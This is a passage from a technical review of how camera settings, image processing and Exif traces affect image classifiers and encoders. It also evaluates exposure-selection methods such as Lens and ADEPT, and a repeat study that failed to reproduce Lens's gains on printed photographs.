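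The type of sensor hardly mattered. A detector trained on raw images from a monochrome, colour or mostly clear sensor scored between 0.786 and 0.795 on images from any of the three. Gamma had a much larger effect when it differed between training and test images. Detectors did about equally well at different exponents if the training and test images used the same one, but poorly if the exponents differed by more than 0.1. The mismatch evidently caused the loss, since images at each exponent contained enough information to find the cars.

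Exposure control gave the opposite result. Detectors scored only 0.69 to 0.71 on images metered on the brightest part of the whole frame, often the sky, whichever images they had trained on. But a detector trained on those dark images scored 0.77 on images metered for the road ahead. The loss is therefore explained by the quality of the test images rather than the detector's unfamiliarity with them.

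The gamma result may exaggerate the problem for ordinary models. A detector trained on 3000 pictures with a single tone curve had no examples from which to learn to tolerate others, whereas the web photographs used to train ordinary models come from many cameras with different tone curves.

White balance is a more familiar source of variation. A camera that misjudges the colour of the light leaves an orange or blue cast. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, argue that people discard such pictures, so web datasets contain few of them. This would be capture bias in colour, but they don't report how many such pictures the datasets contain.

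One study tested six ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to ResNet-101, on pictures with simulated white-balance errors. For each picture, the method finds photographs with similar colours that exist in both correctly and incorrectly white-balanced versions, then applies a weighted blend of the colour changes between those versions. It produced ten versions of each picture by combining five colour temperatures with two processing styles. Top-1 accuracy fell by 10 to 11 percentage points in all six models. One of the five temperatures is usually close to the correct one, so a strong colour cast probably reduces accuracy by more than this average.

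A second test avoided the imitation. Afifi and Brown took 518 raw photographs containing objects from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures, and rendered them with different white-balance settings. AlexNet, which they had trained further on CIFAR-10, gave these results:

| Training images | Automatic white balance | Other white-balance settings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 73.4% |
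| With random hue, saturation and brightness | 79.0% | 77.1% |
| With random shifts of red, green and blue | 79.1% | 77.9% |
| With imitated white-balance errors | 79.9% | 78.8% |

The colour casts lowered the original model's score by about 6 points, and training with realistic casts recovered nearly all of that loss. This kind of network could therefore still recognise the objects, and the loss came from the original model's training. Training with crude random colour shifts also recovered most of the loss, so including some variation matters more than making the edits realistic.

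Im and colleagues later found that copies with altered colours hurt CLIP on ImageNet-ES, but they added the copies at test time without retraining the model, so their result does not necessarily contradict the earlier one. It is hard to say how far the 2019 figures apply to current models, because all six ImageNet classifiers are old and today's larger training sets probably contain more colour casts.

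### Five phones, one picture

Photos from different cameras differ in all these ways at once. Cidon and colleagues mounted five phones in front of a screen in a darkened room and photographed the same pictures of bottles, bags and backpacks with each one. MobileNetV2's accuracy was similar across the phones, at 59 to 64%, but for 14 to 17% of the pictures, it was right on at least one phone's photo and wrong on another's. The researchers call this percentage "instability".

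Accuracy can stay similar even when many answers change, because gains and losses cancel. In one experiment, Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick converted the same raw photographs. Accuracy was 50.0% with Photoshop and 54.8% with ImageMagick, but instability, the share of photographs classified correctly in only one version, was 14.1%. About 9.5% of the photographs were therefore classified correctly only with ImageMagick and 4.7% only with Photoshop, a difference of 4.8 points.

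Compression had smaller effects. Saving the photographs as JPEGs at three quality levels changed accuracy by at most half a point but gave 7.6% instability, and saving them in four file formats gave 9.7%. The phones' processors made no difference when every phone received identical pixels.

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because instability rises with the number of versions of each image. If a model erred at random on 5% of images, its results would differ across two versions 9.5% of the time and across five versions 23% of the time. The 14.1% for two conversion programs is therefore more serious than the similar figure for five phones. Measuring the flip rate between pairs of versions would make the results comparable.

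Another test by Cidon and colleagues casts doubt on their view that processing and compression cause most of the disagreement between phones. They took raw images from the two phones that could supply them and converted both in the same way, but instability fell by only about 11.5% of its previous value. They suggest that the phones may already have processed the "raw" files. Differences in lenses, sensors and position on the mount, along with chance noise between shots, could also account for much of the remaining instability. The phones were photographing a screen, so some of the differences may not occur with real objects.

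Most of the changed answers were for pictures where the model had low confidence with both phones, so a tiny difference was enough to change the result. In a more troubling minority, the model had high confidence with one phone and low confidence with the other. Further training reduced the disagreement. Instability between the Samsung and the iPhone was 7.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on Samsung photographs, and 3.9% when the training also penalised differences between the model's internal features for matching photographs from the two phones. Accuracy also rose slightly with the added penalty.

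## Camera settings as cues in image encoders

Even a sharp, well-exposed photograph can mislead a model, because lenses, sensors and processing leave faint marks in the pixels that the model can learn to use. If most of the cup pictures in its training data came from phones, the marks of a phone help to predict "cup". The resulting errors tend towards whatever the training data paired with that kind of camera. Predictions can also change between equally bright pictures for other reasons, such as random noise, and those changes need not follow this pattern.

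### Embeddings, probes and neighbours

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. One version of CLIP uses 768 numbers. Pictures with similar content should get similar embeddings. Developers often build search engines, classifiers and detectors on top of an encoder without training it further, so any oddity in the embeddings affects those systems too.

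A linear probe tests what information an embedding contains. The researcher leaves the encoder unchanged and trains a classifier to predict a camera setting such as ISO from a weighted sum of the embedding values. If the classifier predicts ISO better than chance, the embeddings contain information related to ISO, though this information may not affect other tasks.

Nearest-neighbour classification tests which pictures the encoder gives similar embeddings. It finds the k labelled pictures whose embeddings are closest to that of a new picture and gives the new picture their most common label.

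Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) applied both tests to 47 encoders in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. Twenty-four of them (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP models) learned from captions, and 11 learned from ImageNet's labels. The other 12, including DINOv2, were self-supervised, meaning they learned without labels, largely by matching altered versions of the same picture.

### Reading the settings from a strip of pixels

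The probes for camera settings needed photographs with Exif data, so Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 from Flickr. This dataset, FlickrExif, covers January 2000 to August 2024, with at most ten pictures per photographer per month. The probes had to choose among these classes:

| Property | Range | Classes | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera maker | nine makers | 9 | 11.1% |
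| Shutter time | 1/1000 to 1/30 s | 16 | 6.3% |
| f-number | 1.8 to 11 | 17 | 5.9% |
| ISO | 50 to 3200 | 16 | 6.3% |
| Focal length | 4 to 200 mm | 13 | 7.7% |

A probe could predict camera settings by recognising the scene. Night pictures usually have a high ISO, for example, so a probe that detects night will appear to detect ISO. To limit this, Ramos and colleagues masked the central 95% of every picture. If the mask is a centred square, it leaves a border less than three pixels wide on an image of 224 × 224 pixels. They also used different photographers for the training and test sets, so that a probe couldn't rely on one person's favourite camera and subject.

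The encoders predicted the capture properties well above chance. All the caption-trained encoders exceeded 20% accuracy for camera maker, and some passed 30%. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports 23.8% for maker and 11.9% for aperture with an ordinary ResNet-50. The aperture figure is low, though it is twice the guessing rate. Accuracy is a strict measure here because the aperture classes are only about a third of a stop apart and a near miss counts as a complete miss. The average error in stops would be more informative.

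The mask controls well for objects but less well for light, because a thin border can still be black at night or blue under a clear sky, and both are clues to the settings. The probes therefore don't show that the encoders detect sensor noise or lens blur. Accuracy rose when Ramos and colleagues removed the mask, which fits their suspicion that settings and subjects are correlated.

They also ran the probes on ImageNet-ES, where the subject of a picture can't be used to predict the camera setting because every picture appears at every setting. All three kinds of encoder again did well above chance, but many of those captures are visibly dark or bright.

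The conference version of *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* reported larger differences between kinds of encoder, with self-supervised encoders and SigLIP performing close to chance. That version masked the central 90% of each image's area before cropping. If an encoder's software shrinks a picture to a height of 256 pixels and then crops the central 224, the mask is about 243 pixels high and covers the entire crop. The revised version masks after cropping and reports smaller differences, so the mask may have caused part of the original contrast.

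### Neighbours from the same kind of camera

Ramos and colleagues next checked how often a picture's nearest neighbours came from the same kind of camera (smartphone or conventional). Random guessing would give about 50%. The table seems to list the encoders with the highest and lowest rates for each kind of training.

| Encoder | Trained on | 10 nearest | 50 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | captions | 70.0% | 67.6% |
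| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | captions | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | labels | 57.1% | 55.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | labels | 53.1% | 52.4% |
| MoCo v3 ViT-B | pictures alone | 58.3% | 54.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | pictures alone | 54.1% | 53.0% |

CLIP stands out, but this test used whole pictures without a mask. People often photograph lunch with phones and birds with long lenses, so an encoder that groups pictures purely by subject would also group them by camera to some extent. Sets of pictures taken by one photographer at one event could raise the rates too. These sets are probably not the main cause for CLIP, because its rate hardly falls between 10 and 50 neighbours, and most sets should be too small to fill 50 neighbours.

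### When processing matches the wrong class

Software processing is easier to control, because a researcher can apply it to any picture. Ramos and colleagues varied JPEG compression, sharpening, resizing and the interpolation method for resizing. Probes could predict several of these very accurately. For six kinds of JPEG compression, accuracy exceeded 80% with the best caption-trained encoders, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

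They then tested, in five set-ups, whether the processing changed what a nearest-neighbour classifier recognised. In each, the labelled pictures had either the same processing as the test picture or a different kind. This table uses invented similarity scores to show the mechanism. A labelled picture scores 0.70 if it is of the right class and 0.66 if it is of a wrong one, and matching processing adds 0.06 to either score.

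| Set-up | Processing of right class | Processing of wrong classes | Right class scores | Wrong classes score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-same | same | same | 0.76 | 0.72 | right |
| All-diff | different | different | 0.70 | 0.66 | right |
| Pos-same | same | different | 0.76 | 0.66 | right |
| Neg-same | different | same | 0.70 | 0.72 | wrong |
| Uniform | random mix | random mix | up to 0.76 | up to 0.72 | right |

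The answer is wrong only if the bonus for matching processing (0.06) exceeds the advantage of the right class (0.04) and only the wrong classes get the bonus.

JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, and the effect of interpolation was mostly negligible. Caption-trained encoders were affected most and self-supervised ones least. In one published example from a caption-trained ConvNeXt-L, one of the most affected encoders, four of the ten nearest images were of the right class in All-same, eight in Pos-same and two in Neg-same. For the ResNet-50 that Stojnić and colleagues tested, the accuracy gap between Pos-same and Neg-same was 2.7 percentage points for JPEG compression and 4.2 for resizing.

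All-diff and Uniform were typically only slightly worse than All-same. A conventional robustness test resembles All-diff because it changes every test picture without linking the change to a class, so it would miss most of this effect. CLIP models may have done so well on SNAP, despite the strong traces in their embeddings, because SNAP covers the same range of settings for every class.

Pos-same and Neg-same are extreme cases, and Ramos and colleagues had to build a separate labelled set for each test picture to create them. But a carelessly collected dataset can come close. Suppose a classifier for cups and bowls uses labelled pictures in which all the cups were photographed with phones and all the bowls with older digital cameras. With the same invented scores, and the bonus now given for a matching camera, a new phone picture of a cup scores 0.76 against the cups and 0.66 against the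 bowls. The classifier is right, but 0.06 of its 0.10 margin comes from the camera match. A cup photographed with an older camera scores 0.70 against the cups and 0.72 against the bowls, so the classifier labels it a bowl.

The classifier gets everything right on a held-out part of the collection, because that part contains only cups photographed with phones and bowls photographed with older cameras. If users later take half of their cup photos with older cameras, it gets half of the cup photos wrong. Adding one labelled photo of a cup from an older camera would fix a classifier that uses only the nearest neighbour, and one that takes a majority vote of the ten nearest neighbours would need six such photos.

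### The same scene from two cameras

Because the camera can't be changed after a photograph is taken, Ramos and colleagues built PairCams, a dataset of 730 scenes that they photographed twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older device, usually a compact camera. They took both photographs from the same angle, without flash, and with automatic exposure and white balance.

The test gives the encoder one photograph, and the encoder must rank the other device's photograph of the same scene above pictures of all the other scenes. In one version, those other pictures come from the same type of camera as the query, so the camera marks favour the wrong pictures. In the other version, they come from the same type of camera as the correct match, so the marks favour no picture over another.

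All 47 encoders did worse when the wrong pictures shared the query's camera type. Caption-trained encoders lost the most. One fell from near-perfect to below 85%, so in more than 15% of its searches the top result was a different scene taken with the same type of camera. The paper's claim that encoders "consistently fail" here is too strong, since most searches still succeeded. But this is much better evidence than the neighbour rates on Flickr, because every scene was photographed with both types of camera, so the subject can't explain the difference.

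PairCams provides evidence about cameras but cannot isolate the effect of individual settings. A 2019 phone and a 2008 compact differ in lens, sensor, noise reduction, sharpening and probably depth of field, and each sets its exposure automatically. Ramos and colleagues showed that embeddings contain information about JPEG compression and resizing, and that this information changes predictions on otherwise identical pictures. For shutter time, aperture, ISO and focal length, they showed only that a probe can predict the setting from the embeddings. They did not test whether a difference in ISO alone makes a photo of a cup more likely to be misclassified.

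### Why caption-trained encoders keep the traces

Ramos and colleagues suspect the cause is weak augmentation, meaning too little random alteration of the training pictures. DINOv2's training shifts colours, turns some pictures grey and blurs others, which destroys many of the faint marks. Training on captions usually changes the pixels very little.

To test this, they trained a small CLIP-style model on YFCC15M with and without these alterations, both from scratch and from a pretrained model. With the alterations, probes were much worse at identifying how images had been processed, and the processing affected recognition much less. The reductions were smaller and less consistent for camera properties. SigLIP models are an exception, because they encode less information about JPEG compression than other caption-trained encoders even though they were also trained without heavy augmentation.

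Augmentation explains how the marks can disappear, but not why an encoder would use them. Stojnić and colleagues propose that the marks predict the subject. They sorted about 40 million captioned web images with Exif data into 6238 topics and found, for example, that football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of building plots. Shutter times differ between pictures of birds and kitchens, and apertures differ between pictures of weddings and eyewear. Capture conditions can vary between classes in this way even if every condition is equally common overall, so correcting a dataset's capture bias would not necessarily remove these differences.

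Their clearest experiment again uses JPEG compression. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied how often its pictures had that setting. A picture's setting could therefore narrow the 1000 possible classes to about 45. As the link grew stronger, a ResNet-50's embeddings contained more information about compression, and also about resizing, camera maker and aperture, which the experiment had not linked to the classes. With a strong link, accuracy fell on the ordinary test pictures but rose on test pictures with the same link, evidently because the classifier had come to rely on compression.

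These links were mostly much stronger than any in the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues measure association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The association between JPEG settings and class was 0.047 in ImageNet, and roughly 0.8 when 80% of the pictures had their class's setting. With 1000 classes and about 1.3 million pictures, chance alone would produce a value of about 0.03 unless they corrected for it. The experiment therefore shows that such a shortcut can form, but it is weaker evidence of how much of a shortcut ImageNet itself creates.

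They drew three sets of 6.4 million web images, with a stronger than usual, ordinary or weaker link between topic and camera (maker, aperture, shutter time and ISO). Models trained on the stronger link were worse at recognising subjects and lost more in the PairCams search. This supports the shortcut explanation, but the selection also changed the mix of topics. A model that recognises subjects poorly favours the right answer by a smaller margin, so even an unchanged camera bonus would mislead it more often. The probes showed no clear trend, so they do not rule out this alternative.

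Stojnić and colleagues also tried two remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet. The first was augmentation with colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur. The second was a layer, added after training, that alters the embeddings so that a classifier can't easily predict the JPEG settings from them.

| Remedy | Probe for maker | Probe for aperture | Loss in PairCams search | ImageNet accuracy |
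|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 11.9% | 3.5 points | 78.2% |
| Augmentation | 21.4% | 11.1% | 1.6 points | 77.3% |
| Extra layer | 19.4% | 11.4% | 2.3 points | 77.2% |
| Both | 18.9% | 10.5% | 1.6 points | 76.5% |

Augmentation reduced the drop in search performance from 3.5 points to 1.6 but barely changed how well a probe could predict aperture from the embeddings. The amount of camera information in an embedding is therefore a poor guide to how much harm that information does. However, the differences in search performance are small. If every PairCams photograph served as a query, 3.5 points would be about 51 searches and 1.6 points about 23.

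SNAP's equally bright pictures would also allow a direct test of camera settings. A researcher could label pictures of cups taken at f/5.6 and bottles taken at f/22, all at the same light level, ISO and EV offset, and use them to classify new pictures of cups taken at both apertures. The researcher would then repeat the test with the labelled cups at f/22 and the labelled bottles at f/5.6. The objects would stay the same, so any change in the answers would come from the settings. Pairs of pictures that differ in ISO and shutter time would test noise in the same way. Running these tests on encoders that differ only in augmentation, with several training runs of each, would use real camera settings to test the explanation that Ramos and colleagues favour.

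### Training on Exif data deliberately

Some researchers want an encoder to capture these traces. *EXIF as Language* trains one encoder for small image patches and another for Exif records. Given N patches and their N records, training pulls each patch's embedding towards that of its own record and away from those of the other N − 1 records. It likewise pulls each record's embedding towards that of its own patch and away from those of the other patches. The model never has to predict an exact shutter time or ISO, a task its developers consider error-prone.

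Embeddings that retain camera traces are useful in forensic work, where the camera matters more than the subject. Earlier researchers used Exif data to find splices, in which someone has pasted part of one photograph into another. *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) uses Exif tags as a training signal for distinguishing photographs from generated pictures. Stojnić and colleagues found that their ResNet-50s with the strong JPEG shortcut were better at detecting generated pictures than one trained on the original ImageNet. Removing camera traces may therefore make an encoder better at finding the same object in two photographs but worse at detecting fakes.

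## Choosing camera settings for the model

Auto exposure is designed to produce a brightness that looks right to people. If a model does better on darker, brighter or less noisy pictures, choosing camera settings to suit the model should raise accuracy without retraining. Researchers have tried this using lookup tables, the model's confidence and trained controllers. The largest reported gains come from photographs of screens and prints, and a small repeat experiment with new prints did not reproduce them.

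### A lookup table for detectors

Wu and Tsotsos built a controller that uses a table of each detector's average precision at each light level, based on their 2017 grid of shutter times and gains. A light sensor measures the illuminance, and the controller picks the shutter time and gain with the highest average precision at that level, interpolating between levels where necessary.

The raw tables were too noisy to use directly. At 800 lux, 13 of the 64 combinations tied for DPM's best score, and some of them lay far apart in the grid. Wu and Tsotsos therefore smoothed each table by averaging every score with its neighbours. They tried three strengths of smoothing, set by a parameter σ, and compared the results with the camera's auto exposure:

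| Choice of settings | DPM | BoW | R-CNN | SPP-net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Controller, σ = 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Controller, σ = 1 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Controller, σ = 2 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

With the best σ for each detector, the gains are 0.12 for DPM, 0.13 for BoW and 0.06 for SPP-net. These figures slightly overstate the controller's benefit because they depend on choosing σ after seeing the test results. With σ = 1 throughout, DPM's gain shrinks to 0.09 and the other two stay the same. In their text, Wu and Tsotsos list DPM, BoW and R-CNN as the detectors that improved, but they probably meant SPP-net rather than R-CNN, which scored lower than it did with auto exposure at every σ.

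The dataset has only 35 combinations of object and light level, so a few detections could change these scores noticeably. The comparison may also have understated how well auto exposure can perform. In one dim scene, the camera raised the average brightness of the frame so far that the area around the object was overexposed. The camera can meter on a chosen region, but Wu and Tsotsos left this setting and the target brightness at their defaults. Metering on the object might have helped, and it would not have required any knowledge of the detector.

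A table indexed by light level also does not account for where the light falls. A cup under a lamp and a cup in front of a window can give the same sensor reading but need different exposures. *Neural auto-exposure for high-dynamic range object detection* (Onzon, Mannan and Heide, 2021) used a neural network to set the exposure for such high-contrast scenes. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) object in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* that this and similar work covered only a narrow range of exposures in tightly constrained environments. Their method, Lens, needs neither a table nor a trained controller.

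### How Lens chooses a picture

Lens takes several pictures of a scene and keeps the one on which the model is most confident:

1. It chooses a set of candidate camera settings, up to 27 in the published tests.
2. The camera takes one picture at each candidate setting.
3. The model classifies all the pictures in one batch.
4. Lens gives each picture a quality score, which is the model's confidence in its top label.
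5. It keeps the picture with the highest score and uses the model's answer for it.

A classifier produces a raw score for every label, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The confidence is the largest of these numbers:

quality(x) = max over labels c of softmax(f(x))_c

where f(x) stands for the model's raw scores for picture x. Suppose a model labels a dark picture "bowl" with confidence 0.38, a medium one "cup" with 0.81 and a bright one "lampshade" with 0.55. Lens keeps the medium picture and answers "cup". If the model had labelled the bright picture "lampshade" with 0.90, Lens would have kept that one and been wrong. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which is worst in models whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

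Confidence still worked better than the alternatives tested. With ResNet-18 on ImageNet-ES, which consists of photographs of a screen, Lens reached 73.8% accuracy using confidence and between 47.2% and 53.4% using four scores designed to detect unfamiliar images.

Taking 27 pictures is slow, so Baek and colleagues also tested smaller sets of candidate settings. They report capture times of 2.41 seconds for all 27 settings and 0.16 seconds for the 18 fastest. These figures match the shutter times alone: nine exposures each of 1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 s add up to 2.41 seconds, and dropping the 1/4 s exposures leaves 0.16 seconds. A camera also needs time to change its settings. Kim, Yang and Kim (2026), in *ADEPT*, measured this delay at an average of 59 milliseconds per frame on a robot's camera. At that rate, changing settings would add about a second to 18 captures.

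### A test on printed photographs

Room lighting has little effect on a glowing screen, so Baek and colleagues made a second dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, from prints. They printed each of the 1000 test pictures from ImageNet-ES on a separate A4 PVC sheet and fixed it to a board in a small dark room, 28 cm from the camera. Two lamps gave six lighting conditions that differed in brightness and direction. Under each condition, the camera took five pictures of each print with automatic settings and 27 with manual settings, for 192,000 in total. A person then marked the printed picture in one frame, and software cropped the same area from all the others.

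The table gives the average accuracy of 12 models, which scored 90.7% on the original files. Oracle selection uses the right answer to choose the capture on which the model does best.

| Choice of settings | ImageNet-ES (screen) | ImageNet-ES-Diverse (prints) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Average of 27 manual settings | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Best single setting for both datasets | 73.4% | 58.3% |
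| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Oracle selection | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Lens was about 26 points more accurate than auto exposure on both datasets. Averaged over the two, EfficientNet-B3 with Lens was about 7 points more accurate than OpenCLIP-h with auto exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 50 times as many parameters. Some of the pictures Lens chose were so dark or bright that people might struggle to make out details. Baek and colleagues conclude that models and people need different pictures, and that the best setting depends on the model and the scene.

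The results for fixed settings make the second conclusion doubtful. On the prints, a single setting for every model, picture and lighting condition came within 1.5 points of Lens. It fell 12 points short on the screen photographs, but Baek and colleagues say they chose it by average accuracy over both datasets, and a glowing screen needs less exposure than a printed sheet. The original ImageNet-ES results include each model's best manual setting for the screen alone, and these settings beat Lens by 1 to 4 points for all 11 models that appear in both studies. Both kinds of fixed setting were chosen using the results themselves, but with only 27 options and 1000 pictures, this should add little to their accuracy. Most of Lens's advantage over auto exposure therefore seems to come from avoiding exposures that were wrong for nearly every picture, rather than from fitting the exposure to each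 one.

The time savings also depend on whether the camera photographs a screen or prints. With EfficientNet-B0, restricting Lens to the nine exposures of 1/1000 s lowered accuracy only from 77.8% to 77.6% on the screen photographs, but from 39.6% to 4.9% on the prints. The printed sheets reflected too little light for such short exposures.

### Using several captures at once

The "Measurement Plasticity" method of Im and colleagues, which has the same senior author as Lens, is meant to avoid Lens's errors of overconfidence. It compares each capture with ordinary ImageNet pictures, using the average and spread of the values in the first three layers of a CLIP model. It keeps the five captures that most resemble ImageNet and makes 64 versions of each by cropping and flipping. Of these 320 versions, it keeps the 3% with the least uncertain predictions and chooses the label by a vote among those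 predictions.

Im and colleagues also varied the choice of captures while keeping the voting:

| Captures used | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES-Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| One, with the highest confidence (as in Lens) | 84.3% | 65.1% |
| One, most like ImageNet | 85.5% | 65.3% |
| Five, at random | 86.5% | 61.9% |
| Five, with the highest confidence | 87.0% | 66.8% |
| Five, most like ImageNet | 87.9% | 67.3% |
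| All 27 | 87.3% | 66.4% |

Most of the improvement over Lens comes from using more captures. Using five captures instead of one adds about two points, whichever score is used to select them, while selecting by resemblance to ImageNet instead of confidence adds between 0.3 and 1.2 points. Voting over versions of all 27 captures, with no selection, comes within a point of the full method.

Resemblance to ImageNet may also work better as a guide in this test than it would elsewhere, because both datasets consist of photographs of ImageNet pictures. When Im and colleagues took the reference values from LAION instead, their method and Lens both reached 82.45% accuracy on ImageNet-ES with a plain CLIP model. Their method still led by 2.7 points on the prints. The score is also sensitive to which layers it compares. Using all 12 instead of the first three lowered accuracy on the prints from 67%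 to 18%.

The method needs several pictures of a static scene, and Im and colleagues suggest uses such as inspection and fixed security cameras. They tested it only on the two recaptured datasets, so any flaw in how those photographs were made also affects their results.

### New prints, and no advantage

Yuan and colleagues tested whether Lens still has an advantage when the prints are made and photographed differently. They photographed a random 20 of the 1000 pictures under five brightness levels, with the same 27 manual settings as before and three automatic shots. They used two print sizes and two zoom levels. The small prints had one dot per pixel at 600 dots per inch, so a picture 500 pixels wide was only about 2 cm wide. The large prints were 13 cm wide.

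They also photographed four real objects (scale models of a dog, a frog and two cars) under three lighting conditions, including one with the lamp behind the object, and with 288 manual settings. The table gives averages over 12 model configurations, and its first row is for the same 20 pictures in the released dataset. The best fixed setting in each row is the one with the highest average accuracy.

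| Photographs | Auto exposure | Lens | Best fixed setting | Average of manual settings | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released ImageNet-ES-Diverse | 28.4% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 19.8% | 74.6% |
| Small print, 28 mm lens | 53.9% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 31.2% | 79.2% |
| Small print, 70 mm lens | 60.9% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 37.4% | 81.3% |
| Large print, 28 mm lens | 86.3% | 85.1% | 86.7% | 56.4% | 94.7% |
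| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 58.9% | 95.8% |
| Real objects | 62.5% | 51.4% | 54.9% | 41.3% | 97.9% |

Lens beat auto exposure by about 21 points on the released photographs but was slightly behind in all four new arrangements. Yuan and colleagues used the small print with the 28 mm lens to try to reconstruct the original procedure. Lens scored about the same on the released photographs and the reconstruction, at 49.0% and 52.3%, but auto exposure rose from 28.4% to 53.9%. Much of Lens's original advantage therefore came from unusually poor auto-exposure photographs.

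Twenty prints are too few to show that auto exposure is better than Lens. Each model was tested on 100 combinations of print and light level, five per print, so the gaps of 0.6 to 1.6 points in the new arrangements could easily be chance. The 21-point advantage on the released photographs is firmer, since Baek and colleagues found a similar one on all 1000 pictures. With the large prints, the three ResNet configurations and EfficientNet-B0 all gained 2 to 9 points from Lens, while most of the stronger models did worse with it. Lens may still help weaker models, but a test with more prints is needed to confirm this.

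The evidence from real objects is even more limited. Four objects under three lights give 12 cases per model, so auto exposure's 11-point lead is little more than one case. Lens also chose from 288 pictures instead of 27, which gave it more chances to pick one where the model was confident but wrong.

### What may have gone wrong with the automatic pictures

Yuan and colleagues describe the automatic pictures in the released dataset as noticeably darker and blurrier than their own. They offer four possible explanations but do not test any of them separately.

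One possible explanation for the gap between the released dataset and the reconstruction is the quality of the printing and recapture, including scale, focus and later resizing. Print size matters, since going from small to large prints raised accuracy with auto exposure by 27 to 32 points. But size in pixels alone can't explain the gap. One picture measures 278 × 208 pixels in the released files and 310 × 235 in the reconstruction, which are similar sizes, yet accuracy with auto exposure was almost twice as high in the reconstruction.

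The camera may also have metered on the wrong part of the scene. If the released files have the camera's full resolution, a crop of 278 × 208 pixels fills only 0.2% of the frame. A meter that responded mostly to the surrounding white sheet would make the picture too dark, as happens with a snowfield. This would fit both the dark pictures and the success of a single manual setting. However, the picture filled about as little of the frame in the reconstruction, where auto exposure did as well as Lens. For this explanation to hold, the white sheet must have affected one camera's metering much more than the other's.

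That is conceivable, because Baek and colleagues used a Canon and Yuan and colleagues used a Sony, and each maker has its own rules for metering, automatic ISO and tone curves. The lighting also differed, but Yuan and colleagues see no sign that the original lamps were unusually difficult to meter. To settle the matter, researchers would need the original uncropped photographs with their metadata, or new experiments that change one factor at a time.

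Until then, the original result is evidence about one camera photographing small prints, and does not reliably show how much a robot or phone would gain. The repetition is similarly limited because its lamp stood roughly in front of the print and changed only in brightness. Lens has been tested under strong backlight, which often causes auto-exposure errors, only in the experiment with four scale models.

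### Why oracle selection promises too much

Yuan and colleagues found no average advantage for Lens, but they see remaining potential in the high scores of oracle selection. On the small prints with the 28 mm lens, it was 25 points better than auto exposure. Much of such a gap can be luck. If a model is right on each of n captures with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it is right on at least one is

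1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and n = 27, this is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%. A model that is right once in 20 tries would therefore appear able to reach 75% accuracy if the camera chose its settings well. With the 288 settings used for the real objects, a model that is right 1% of the time would appear able to reach 94%.

Real captures are not independent, because neighbouring settings give similar pictures and an easy object is easy to recognise at many of them. On the released versions of the 20 prints, the models were right on 19.8% of the manual captures. If the captures were independent, that success rate would give an oracle score above 99%. If each model were either right on all the captures of a scene or wrong on all of them, the oracle would score 19.8%. The actual score was 74.6%, between the two, but we can't tell from this how many of the oracle's successes were lucky.

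The ImageNet-ES results suggest that some of oracle selection's correct answers come from repeated attempts at the same picture. Oracle selection scored 95.4%, while the same models scored 90.7% on the original files. A photograph of a screen can't contain more detail of a picture than the file on display, but oracle selection allowed 27 attempts at each picture, compared with one for the original file.

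For a fairer estimate, a researcher would take two photographs at every setting, pick the best setting using the first photographs, and score the model on the second photograph at that setting. A setting that suits the scene would usually work again, but one that succeeded by chance often would not. The best fixed setting already provides a more cautious estimate, since it has to work for many pictures. In Yuan and colleagues' four arrangements of prints, it beat auto exposure by at most 1.3 points.

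### A controller for a moving robot

A moving camera can't photograph the same view 27 times, and a long exposure blurs the picture. *ADEPT*, which shares its senior author with Lens, addresses these problems for a different task, estimating the distance to every point in a picture. Kim and colleagues describe Lens as a method for nearly still scenes and did not include it in their comparison. The paper is not a reply to Yuan and colleagues.

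The controller's training data came from a small robot driven repeatedly along the same path with 16 combinations of exposure time and gain. For each viewpoint, depth-camera measurements showed which combination gave the distance model the smallest error. A small network then learned to estimate, from a single picture, how far the distance model's output was from its output on the best picture of that viewpoint. As the robot drives, this network scores each new picture, and the controller uses the recent scores to choose the settings for the next. The controller also limits the exposure to 16 milliseconds when the robot moves fast and 8 when it spins.

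Kim and colleagues tested the controller in three indoor layouts at three light levels, with five runs of each. Its average error was 0.061 of the true distance, compared with 0.071 for the camera's auto exposure, a reduction of 14.6%. Its average error was lower than auto exposure's in all nine conditions. It was also 10% better than the best earlier controller in the test.

This is stronger evidence for model-specific control than the prints provide, because the scenes were real and the robot was moving. Still, the three layouts resembled those used in training, and the advantage may not come entirely from fitting the camera to the model. In one example, auto exposure blurred a table leg by exposing for too long during a spin. A simple cap on exposure time would reduce such blur for any model, but Kim and colleagues did not test auto exposure with a cap. Their own controller had both a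 cap and a brightness check. Removing both raised its error by about 5% in the one condition they tried, which suggests that the rest of the controller also contributes to the advantage.

### A robot arm in a darkened room

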